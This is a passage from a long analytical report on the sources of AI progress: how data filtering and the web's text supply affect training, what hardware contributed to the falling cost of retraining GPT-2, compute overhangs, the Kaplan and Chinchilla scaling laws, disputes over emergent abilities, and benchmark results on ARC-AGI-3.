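The choice of test probably accounts for much of the gap between 12 and Gundlach's 2 to 4. When Wang and colleagues moved from FineWeb to Ultra-FineWeb, scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose from 59% to 71%, but scores on HellaSwag did not improve. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* shows the same pattern more directly, using a method that ranks web pages by their similarity to the questions in chosen benchmarks and keeps the top tenth. The compute-equivalent gain over no selection averaged 4.7,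 but it ranged from 1.8 on WinoGrande, a test of matching pronouns to nouns, to 10.4 on ARC-Easy.

Selection of this kind can help less on tasks it doesn't target. Models trained on text chosen to match ten common benchmarks ranked first on those benchmarks but third on 39 other tasks, behind models trained on more generally selected text. Models trained on text matched to the 39 tasks instead still did well on the ten benchmarks. Better data therefore brings some general improvement as well as gains specific to the targeted tests. Patel and Han's figure probably includes both, since OLMES consists of the kind of test that curators use to judge their filters.

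### Filtering at larger scales

A small model has little room for what it learns, so it benefits from careful selection. A large one may be able to store the useless material separately and still learn something from it. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the best share of text to keep rises from 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to 30% at 10²³. The fitted formula, with *C* for training compute in FLOP, is

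percentage of tokens to keep = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × *C*^0.25.

Taken literally, it reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than today's largest models use. That is a long extrapolation, and the text had already gone through some cleaning.

Mohri and colleagues took a 670-million-token sample of raw Common Crawl, filtered it in five ways, and trained models of up to a billion parameters on the raw text and each filtered version for as long as training helped. The raw text gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough compute, provided the model had at least 330 million parameters. They also added web pages with the words in random order, and models of that size eventually did better with moderate amounts of this scrambled text than without it. Presumably a model can still learn from a scrambled page about France that "Paris" and "France" belong together.

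With larger samples, raw text needed disproportionately more compute to outperform filtered text. Extending the trend to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that filtering by simple rules would stop helping at about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 2,000 times the compute of today's largest models and ten times a 2030 forecast they cite. They measured loss, and they note earlier evidence that filtering with classifiers can improve benchmark scores without improving the loss on good text. Frontier developers therefore still have reason to filter.

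Both studies nevertheless suggest that the best filter becomes looser as compute grows, so the twelvefold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP may not hold at the frontier, where developers have enough compute to use more of the text. Some gains from selection do persist. The benchmark-matching method kept an advantage of roughly two to three times over earlier filters across a thousandfold range of compute.

### Whether the supply can run out

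Nearly all of Patel and Han's corpora are selections from the same archive, and there is a limit to how much curators can improve a fixed stock. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the high-quality text on the public internet at about 10 trillion tokens and notes that the largest training sets are approaching that amount. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 200 to 500 trillion tokens for all web text. Most of the difference is presumably text that a strict filter would reject, so if very large models can learn from such text, their usable supply is 20 to 50 times larger. Training on the same text more than once extends the supply further, though the benefit declines after about four passes.

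The date when public text will run out is therefore also uncertain. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) cites a projection that developers will have used all of it by 2028, or by 2026 if they overtrain. Overtraining means training a model on more text than is most efficient for its size, which produces a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year in the previous two years. One worry is *model collapse*, in which successive models train on one another's output and produce increasingly uniform text. *Future of AI Models* (2025) reports rising similarity in the text that developers use for training and interprets it as an early sign of collapse, but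 calls its projection preliminary and noisy. Mohri and colleagues consider it unclear whether AI-generated pages will cause harm.

When developers generate synthetic text deliberately, they can choose what the model writes and check the result. Nemotron-CC shows that they can make trillions of tokens this way. Patel and Han didn't test how well synthetic text replaces new human writing, and they think pretraining progress would stall if it were a poor substitute. Video offers a further 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ tokens, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but a frame carries less meaning than a paragraph of text, and extracting the useful information will take new techniques.

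Developers can also pay for data. Millidge noted that Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenues of about $1 billion, which he thought came mostly from preparing data for large AI companies. They sell worked answers by doctors and scientists, among other products. They also sell copies of websites and computer systems where a model can practise tasks through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for success. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data of all kinds. Critics of Millidge's view reply that the companies spend far more on researchers and experiments, and that models keep improving at mathematics with no sign that their developers hire many mathematicians to write examples.

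Developers can buy this material steadily, one subject at a time, which favours gradual progress. If the web's supply dwindles before paid and synthetic data can replace it, the rate of progress will probably fall. Progress could also accelerate, because much of the past improvement in data came from trying a filter, training a model and checking its scores, and AI systems could take over that work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) looks for reasons why a data shortage would stop AI progress from becoming self-reinforcing, and concludes that a shortage would slow this process but not prevent it.

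## Retraining GPT-2 at falling cost: what better chips contributed

Hardware was the other extra source of improvement that Kwa identified for frontier developers. One way to measure its contribution is to compare the cost of training the same model in different years. Training GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 at about 1.5 billion parameters, cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019. Karpathy reproduced it in 2024 for $672, 64 to 74 times less.

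### What each run cost

The lower estimate for 2019 is Karpathy's. In a post that Willison quotes, he writes that OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or $43,008. The higher estimate, about $50,000, is for a copy of the model that Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described soon afterwards in *OpenGPT-2*. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* gives that figure as the value of the cloud computing they used. Neither figure is OpenAI's actual bill. Karpathy's 2024 run took 24 hours on a machine with eight H100s that rented for $28 an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*.

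Karpathy has since cut the cost much further with nanochat. His documentation, *nanochat* (2025), includes a table of record times for matching GPT-2 XL. Latent Space reports a later time of 1.80 hours, and the software company Apidog reports one of 1.65. At about $24 an hour for the machine, the costs are as follows:

| Date | Hours on eight H100s | Approximate cost | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
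| 2024 | 24 | $672 | |
| January 2026 | 3.04 | $73 | New program, with many ideas from the speedrun |
| 2 February 2026 | 2.91 | $70 | 8-bit arithmetic; slightly larger model |
| 5 February 2026 | 2.76 | $66 | More text per training step |
| 4 March 2026 | 2.02 | $48 | Different training text |
| March 2026 | 1.80 | $43 | About 20 adjustments found by an AI agent |
| Later | 1.65 | $40 | |

The target also changed. In 2024 Karpathy matched GPT-2 XL on HellaSwag, while the nanochat runs match its average score on 22 tests and use a different model design.

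Every run since 2024 used the same kind of chip, so better hardware contributed almost nothing to the 17-fold fall in cost since then. The machine's rental price fell by a factor of 1.17, and nearly all the rest of the saving came from the training recipe and the training text. Better chips must therefore have made most of their contribution between 2019 and 2024.

### Dividing up the saving from 2019 to 2024

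Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, divides this saving into three factors.

1. **Cheaper computation.** A TPU v3 device could perform 420 trillion operations a second (420 TFLOP/s) and rented for $8 an hour. He rates an H100 at 1,979 TFLOP/s and $3.44 an hour, which gives about 11 times as many operations per dollar.
2. **Fewer operations.** Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. If OpenAI trained on 100 billion tokens, counting repeats, it needed about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Karpathy needed about a third as many, partly because his text was better and partly because he did not repeat it.
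3. **Better use of the chips.** Dividing $50,000 by 11 and by 3 leaves about $1,515, still 2.25 times what Karpathy paid. Gundlach attributes this remainder to software that keeps the chips busier.

The hardware factor is too high. NVIDIA marks the figure of 1,979 with an asterisk, and a rounder data sheet from NVIDIA (2024) explains that the starred ratings assume sparsity and halve without it. In this mode the chip skips multiplications in matrices where half the numbers are zero, in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training uses dense matrices, which have no such pattern. CodeSOTA's *H100 SXM* (2026) gives the dense 16-bit rating as 989 TFLOP/s. A rating of 1,979 would also suit dense 8-bit arithmetic, but Karpathy's 2024 run used 16-bit numbers. With 989, the hardware factor falls to about 5.5 and the remainder doubles:

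| H100 rating (TFLOP/s) | Hardware factor | Fewer operations | Remainder, from $43,000 | Remainder, from $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,979 | 11 | 3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 989 | 5.5 | 3 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

The larger remainder is plausible. In a week, 32 TPU devices running at full speed could have performed 8.1 × 10²¹ operations, so OpenAI used about 11% of their capacity. Eight H100s could perform 6.8 × 10²⁰ dense operations in a day, and Karpathy's run used about 40% of that. Software can't raise this share above 100%, so after 2024 using more of the chips' capacity could contribute at most another factor of 2.5.

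The correction also reopens the question of how many passes OpenAI made over GPT-2's training text. Published claims include 12, 20 and 100. Gundlach uses 10 and rejects 20 because the remainder would fall below 1, which would imply that newer software used the chips less efficiently. With the dense rating, 20 passes leave a remainder of about 2, which is reasonable. A hundred passes would have needed more operations than the TPUs could perform in a week.

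Rental prices add further uncertainty. CodeSOTA found H100s renting for $1.65 to $6.88 an hour in April 2026. For the same chip, the hardware factor would be 11 at the lowest price and 2.7 at the highest, so part of any measured gain in price-performance reflects the rental market.

A hardware factor of 5.5 accounts for about 41% of the 64-fold cost reduction on a logarithmic scale, compared with 58% under Gundlach's figure. Chips, operations and software each contributed substantially, which fits Kwa's picture of several sources adding up. Two runs five years apart can't show whether the cost fell steadily in between.

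### How hardware provides more compute

The compute available for a training run is

number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × length of the run.

Chip designers raise peak speed by fitting more circuits on a chip and by building circuits for particular tasks. The H100 performs 67 TFLOP/s in general 32-bit arithmetic but 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit matrix multiplication, the main operation in training. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits and use less memory, and going from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the rated speed again.

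In practice, the benefit can be much smaller. When Karpathy introduced 8-bit arithmetic in nanochat, along with a slightly larger model, training time fell by only 4%. Each new number format also gives a one-time gain, and designers can't keep halving the number of bits for long.

Memory bandwidth affects how much of a chip's peak speed a program achieves. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory, and it can perform about 295 dense 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If a program performs fewer operations per byte, the arithmetic circuits sit idle some of the time. Epoch AI found in 2023 that the speed of AI chips had doubled every 2.3 years, while their memory capacity and bandwidth had doubled only about every four.

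Connections between chips matter more as models grow. Training usually takes 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and the optimizer's averages, so GPT-2 XL needs about 24 gigabytes and fits on one H100. A trillion-parameter model needs 16,000 gigabytes, the memory of 200 H100s, which must exchange results throughout training. Gundlach, like Patel and Han, values much of the software for moving data efficiently because such models could not be trained without it. Such software contributed little to the speedrun, where the model is small and the starting program was already well optimized.

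Developers can also train for longer, but a run that starts later can use better chips and methods. If these improve by a factor *g* each year, a run with a fixed end date does the most useful work when it lasts 1/ln *g* years. Hardware that improves by a factor of 5.5 over five years improves by about 1.41 a year. Multiplying this by 1.57, Patel and Han's combined rate for recipes and data, gives *g* = 2.2 and a best length of about 15 months. Epoch AI reached a similar limit of 14 to 15 months in 2022.

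### Better chips and more spending

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, separate better chips from larger budgets. Their formula for a frontier developer's effective training compute after *t* years is

*C* = *C*₀ (*g*ₕ *g*ₐ *g*ᵢ)ᵗ,

where *C*₀ is the starting amount, *g*ₕ is the yearly improvement in operations per dollar, *g*ₐ is the yearly gain from algorithms and data, and *g*ᵢ is the yearly growth in investment. A developer with a fixed budget still benefits from *g*ₕ and *g*ₐ. On a test with a maximum score, such a developer eventually comes close to the leaders. On an open-ended measure, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap may never close.

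Pilz and colleagues (2025) report in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, or grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of their hardware doubled every year. Performance per dollar therefore improved only about 1.26-fold a year, and on a logarithmic scale three quarters of the growth in performance came from spending more.

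Frontier training compute grew even faster, at four- to fivefold a year according to a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, although GPT-5 later broke the pattern by probably using less than GPT-4.5. Longer runs, lower precision and the use of more of a developer's chips for one model can explain why training compute grew faster than the supercomputers.

Kwa's extra source is therefore mostly money. Budgets can rise steadily, but they depend on a few companies and their investors, who respond to the same news about AI. They could all raise or cut spending at the same time, so spending would smooth progress less than independent sources would.

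### Chip generations and new data centres

Chips improve in steps. NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 TFLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, and its successor, released in 2022, performs 989. A developer's total capacity changes more smoothly because it includes chips bought over several years. Suppose a developer has 400 units of capacity and buys 100 more each year. If a new generation of chips doubles the capacity that the same money buys, the developer will add 200 units a year instead of 100, and will have 600 units after the first year instead of 500.

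A new data centre can have a more abrupt effect, because one training run usually needs chips with fast connections between them. The jump is still small by AI Impacts' measure, which counts years of progress at the usual rate. If training compute normally grows 4.5-fold a year, a data centre that allows a run ten times larger than expected puts its owner about 1.5 years ahead. Companies also open data centres at different times, which makes overall progress at the frontier smoother.

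When the trend is steep, a jump must be very large to count by this yardstick. At 4.5-fold growth a year, a ten-year jump, the smallest that AI Impacts calls moderate, would require over three million times the expected compute. Far smaller surprises could still matter a great deal to people trying to keep AI safe.

### Whether a pause stores up a jump

Suppose developers stop large training runs for three years, but companies keep buying chips for other uses and capacity grows 2.5-fold a year. The first run after the pause could be 16 times larger than the last one before it, and nobody would have studied models of intermediate size. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI cited this concern, often called a compute overhang, to argue that developing AGI sooner could make the transition more gradual.

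The size of the overhang depends on whether companies keep buying chips. Many buy them because they expect better models, so a long pause would probably reduce their purchases. If capacity grew only through better price-performance, it would double in three years instead of growing 16-fold. Developers would also lack recipes and data tested at the larger scale, and would have good reason to train intermediate models first. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts in 2023, looked for similar overhangs in other technologies and found no convincing example.

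AI Impacts' formula would not count catching up after a pause as a discontinuity, but the safety concern is how much models change in a short time. That concern is strongest if the pause restricts training but lets companies keep buying chips to run existing models, because demand for hardware would then continue.

### Limits on supply and spending

The leading system that Pilz and colleagues found in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts of power. If the trends continued, the leading system in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Developers could reduce the strain on local grids by spreading a training run over several sites, though communication would be slower.

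The supply of AI chips depends on high-bandwidth memory as well as processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory, and new factories take years to build. By late 2025, demand from AI companies had pushed up the price of ordinary memory too. Epoch AI judged in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power and chip production would be the tightest limits.

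Capital is also limited. If the cost of the leading system kept doubling every year after 2030, it would reach $6.4 trillion in 2035, so spending can't grow at this rate for much longer.

The formula from Fogelson and colleagues gives a rough idea of what would happen if spending levelled off. With yearly factors of 1.26 for hardware, 1.57 for recipes and data, and 2 for spending, effective compute grows about fourfold a year. If spending stayed flat, it would only double each year, which is half the pace on a logarithmic scale. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times more training compute. With flat spending, that increase would take about 6.6 years instead of 3.3.

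The slowdown could be larger, because chip makers pay for research out of sales and AI researchers need chips for experiments. A larger slowdown would reduce the rate of progress without causing a jump, but slower growth in compute would make a later discovery stand out more. A new architecture with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 is worth about 1.7 years of progress when effective compute grows fourfold a year, and about 3.3 years when it only doubles.

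## Scaling laws: smooth loss and abrupt test scores

Kwa counted scaling laws as mild evidence for gradual progress, because a model with slightly more training compute has a slightly lower loss. But few people care about a model's loss for its own sake, and test scores have often changed much more abruptly.

### The first scaling laws

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu, measured how the errors of neural networks fall as the training set grows. The team used about fifty years of GPU time on translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. For language modelling, they trained LSTMs on between 0.1% and 40% of a billion-word dataset. The loss fell as a power law, in proportion to *D*^−0.0656, where *D* is the amount of text. Doubling the text therefore cut the loss by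 about 4.4%, and halving the loss would have taken nearly 39,000 times as much text.

The LSTM results show that language models had smooth scaling laws before the transformer, although one reader claimed otherwise in the discussion of *A Bear Case*. Hestness and his co-workers also compared LSTMs of two depths with another kind of network, and the three curves had the same steepness at different heights. They concluded that a better architecture lowers the curve without making it steeper. However, in the MIT FutureTech study *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues later measured a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs.

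*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) found that a transformer's loss falls as a power law in model size, amount of text and training compute. The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5% if text was plentiful, and ten times more compute lowered it by about 11%. A model could be much wider and shallower than another of the same size and still reach nearly the same loss. The paper reported no sign of the curves flattening, but noted that they must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

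### The formula for loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted the results with

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.

- *E* is the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have this much.
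- *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.

The last two terms make up the reducible loss. Epoch AI researchers later estimated the constants as *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the model's limited size adds 0.081 to the loss and its limited training text adds 0.075, bringing the total to about 1.97.

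At about 6 operations per parameter per token, the training compute is *C* = 6*ND*. If a developer always divides *C* between size and text in the best way, the reducible loss is itself a power law:

*L* − *E* = *K* / *C*^γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β).

Gundlach and colleagues measured γ at about 0.093 for a modern transformer. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about a fifth (10^−0.093 = 0.81). In their fit, the reducible loss falls from 2.80 at 10¹⁶ FLOP to 2.26 at 10¹⁷. They estimate the irreducible loss at 1.9, so the total falls from 4.70 to 4.16. The next tenfold increase removes about a fifth of the remaining reducible loss, or 0.44, and the one after that removes 0.35.

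Estimates of γ vary, and small differences have large consequences:

| Fit | γ | Increase in compute that halves the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 0.093 | 1,700 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original constants | 0.154 | 90 times |
| Epoch AI's corrected constants | 0.178 | 49 times |

Gundlach and colleagues used a different text collection and tokenizer from Hoffmann's, which may explain much of the gap. Whether a study includes the irreducible term *E* matters even more. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that leave it out, as Kaplan's did, find an exponent of about 0.05. Anyone who extrapolates a loss curve over many orders of magnitude should therefore check which of these exponents it uses.

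### The Chinchilla correction

A developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into size. For ten times as much compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion, on about 300 billion tokens each, fewer than two per parameter.

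Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of training text should each grow about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. By the corrected formula, Gopher's limited size added only 0.050 to its loss, while its shortage of text added 0.132. A balanced model could have reached the same loss as Gopher with about half the compute.

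The waste grows with scale. Under Kaplan's rule, the amount of text grows only as *C*^0.27, so the text term falls slowly and comes to dominate the loss. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the penalty by assuming that Hoffmann's formula is correct and working out the loss that Kaplan's allocation would give. They then found the smallest budget that could reach the same loss with the best allocation. Their calculation uses Hoffmann's original constants, rounded to two decimal places for the exponents. Repeating it with the corrected constants gives a smaller penalty:

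| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters under Kaplan's rule | Tokens under Kaplan's rule | Compute penalty, original constants | Compute penalty, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.27 billion | 6 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion | 22 billion | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 10²² | 41 billion | 40 billion | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10²³ | 222 billion | 75 billion | 7.3 | 3.9 |
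| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion | 139 billion | 18 | 7.8 |

At 10²⁴ FLOP, the shortage of text would account for 85% of the reducible loss, but the correction made no difference at the scale of a small experiment. It is therefore a *scale-dependent improvement*, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain grows with training compute. Gundlach and colleagues caution that nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's rule closely, so the table shows how much efficiency developers would have lost by following it, not how much they actually lost.

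The correction needed no new architecture or extra compute, and any developer with enough text could adopt it immediately. On MMLU, Chinchilla scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. In 2021, 73 forecasters expected the best score to reach 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. At that rate of improvement, Chinchilla's score came nearly two years early, though Gopher's was already about a year early. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer and a slightly different mixture of text, so the allocation may not explain the whole gain. Still, the result was a year or two ahead of the forecast, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

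### Errors in the fits

Kaplan's advice was wrong partly because his team's parameter counts left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. In a large model the table is a negligible part of the total, but in a model with about 10 million other parameters it can be half. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, started from the Chinchilla formula, left out the embeddings and simulated models of the sizes Kaplan had used. The best model size then appeared to grow as *C*^0.74 to *C*^0.78, close to Kaplan's *C*^0.73.

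Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, which sets how strongly each training step adjusts the network. Pearce and Song found that the schedule mattered much less than the way of counting. But *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced Kaplan's law by copying both the way of counting and the schedule, including its warm-up period of 1.57 billion tokens for every model.

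Hoffmann's own formula needed correcting too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues published the corrected constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an Epoch AI study. They recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart. The original constants fitted these data poorly and implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had used 20 for Chinchilla and their two other methods also supported 20. The published error margins were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the original authors traced the problem to a setting that made the fitting program stop too early. With that setting corrected, the formula also gives about 20 tokens per parameter.

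*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) concludes that the practical advice still holds after such corrections. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often overtrain their models, using far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

These errors matter for forecasting because Kaplan's curves were smooth and fitted the models he tested, so the mistake was nearly invisible at small scale and had serious consequences only when developers extrapolated. Newer work finds similar weaknesses. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that reasonable choices about how to train the models and fit the curve can lead to different conclusions, and that many papers omit the details needed to check them. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted laws to models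 that all had the same ratio of training text to model size, then used them to predict models with other ratios. Chinchilla's formula explained 78% of the variation on average, and Kaplan's only 50%. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a replacement formula. Its error on distant predictions was about a sixth of Chinchilla's when both were fitted to a restricted set of runs, but the two did about equally well with a full set.

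### Forecasting GPT-4's loss

Scaling laws can still give accurate forecasts when developers keep the recipe fixed. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI describes how it predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of its own computer code that was not in the training data. It fitted

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

to smaller models that it had trained by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the main run began and used no partial results from it. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

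This long extrapolation supports Kwa's view that scaling is predictable. But it is a company's account of its own success, and OpenAI did not publish the constants. OpenAI had also designed its training system so that small runs would help predict the results of large ones, because tuning a run of that size by trial and error was impractical. Part of the smoothness therefore came from the developers' deliberate work.

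Hestness and colleagues worked similarly. When their language models began to deviate from the power law on the largest training sets, they attributed this to badly chosen settings and tuned the models until most of the gap closed. A scaling law describes training that goes well, and researchers rarely plot failed or unstable runs.

### What smooth loss implies for gradual progress

The loss falls smoothly if the inputs grow smoothly. With training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year and γ at 0.093, the reducible loss falls by about 13% a year. But if a government paid for a run with a hundred times the expected compute, by the same formula the reducible loss would fall by 35% at once. Under scaling laws, whether the loss falls gradually therefore depends on whether the inputs grow steadily, which in turn depends on budgets, chip supply and politics.

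The constants also depend on the training recipe and the training text. An improvement with a fixed compute-equivalent gain *g* multiplies the reducible loss by *g*^−γ. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* cites a study in which Muon and a related optimizer gave gains of 1.3 to 1.4 across several scales, which would lower the reducible loss by about 3%. Even a gain of 10 would lower it by only a fifth. Progress therefore looks smooth partly because it is measured in loss, where the exponent is so small that a large advance appears as a modest drop.

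A recipe with a steeper curve is harder to anticipate because it might do slightly worse than the current one in small experiments and much better in a large run. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers who test ideas only at small scale could overlook such a recipe. If a company did try it at full scale, the results could depart sharply from the old trend, and nobody could have predicted the change from data on the old recipe.

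### How small gains in reliability become large gains in success

Kwa himself raised the counterargument that small differences in loss can become large differences in downstream scores. The simplest case is a task with many steps in which one mistake ruins the result. If a model completes each step correctly with probability *p*, it completes all *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
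|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising the accuracy of each step from 0.99 to 0.999 looks like a small gain on a test of single steps. But it raises the success rate from 37% to 90% on a task of 100 steps, and from almost zero to more than a third on a task of 1,000 steps.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Real models can sometimes notice and repair their errors. Suppose a model with a per-step reliability of 0.99 learns to correct nine in ten of its mistakes. It still makes as many initial mistakes, but it now fails at only one step in a thousand, and its success on the 100-step task rises to 90%. A new skill like this could have a large effect on task success without changing the average loss much.

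Knowing the exact losses of Gopher and Chinchilla would not have been enough to predict their test scores, because a lower loss can improve some scores much more than others. On a test of predicting Wikipedia text, Gopher's perplexity was 7.75 and Chinchilla's was 7.16, which means Chinchilla's loss was about 4% lower. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla may have seen more of this test during training, since it trained on more text. On a difficult reading-comprehension exam, Chinchilla scored 82.3% and Gopher 71.6%, but on HellaSwag the gap was only 80.8% to 79.2%. Of the 57 subjects in MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51, equally well on two and worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

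### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller models do not, and they collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right, and the score then rose sharply at around 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. They argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating the scores of small models. However, they plotted scores against compute on a logarithmic axis, and each model family contained only a handful of models, so a step between two neighbouring models could represent several times more compute, or about a year of growth at the frontier.

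Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two measures that give no partial credit. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, and the other requires the model to rank the right choice first. When they gave GPT-3 models credit for getting part of a sum right, the improvement looked smooth. When they used more test questions, they also found that small models that had seemed to score zero did slightly better than chance.

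The formula for many steps explains this result, because steady gains in accuracy on each step can produce an abrupt rise in the test score. Suppose an answer has five digits and the model must get all of them right. If its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its score for complete answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%.

This reply is less conclusive than its title suggests. The strict score may be the right one for some purposes, since a bank can't use a sum with only four of its five digits correct. Some jumps also remained when the score gave partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found tasks on which models still stayed at chance level until their pretraining loss fell below a certain point. Both sides can therefore accept that useful performance sometimes rises abruptly, but they disagree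 about whether anyone measuring the right quantity would have predicted the rise.

### Predicting scores from loss

Researchers have since tried to forecast the scores themselves. They usually predict the loss from the compute, then convert the loss into accuracy using a curve fitted to smaller models. The second step is less reliable. If the small models all score near chance, they give little information about where the curve will begin to rise. On a multiple-choice test, accuracy also depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong answer, which can change even when its probability for the right answer rises smoothly.

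Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results and found that scores followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. On other tasks they stayed flat, got worse or changed direction. Minor changes in the experiment could also reverse a trend.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They fitted accuracy directly to compute, without first predicting loss, using models of up to 17 billion parameters and a fixed ratio of training text to model size. A simple power law fitted several popular benchmarks well and gave better forecasts than the two-step method. The two results are compatible because Krajewski's team held fixed much of what varies among published models. Scores seem to be predictable when one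 developer uses one recipe on familiar tests, but most of the cases where a forecaster would worry about a surprise fall outside those conditions.

Letting a model attempt each problem many times reveals an ability while its single-attempt score is still close to zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts. Repeated attempts therefore give forecasters data from an earlier part of the curve.

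### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, rose quickly. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player must explore each one to discover the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of them. At release, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to the revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July, and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September using its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

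Astra's score depended heavily on the harness. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats the 62.7% score as the one to compare with other models. The 37-point difference came from software around the model, which a scaling law for pretraining loss does not cover.

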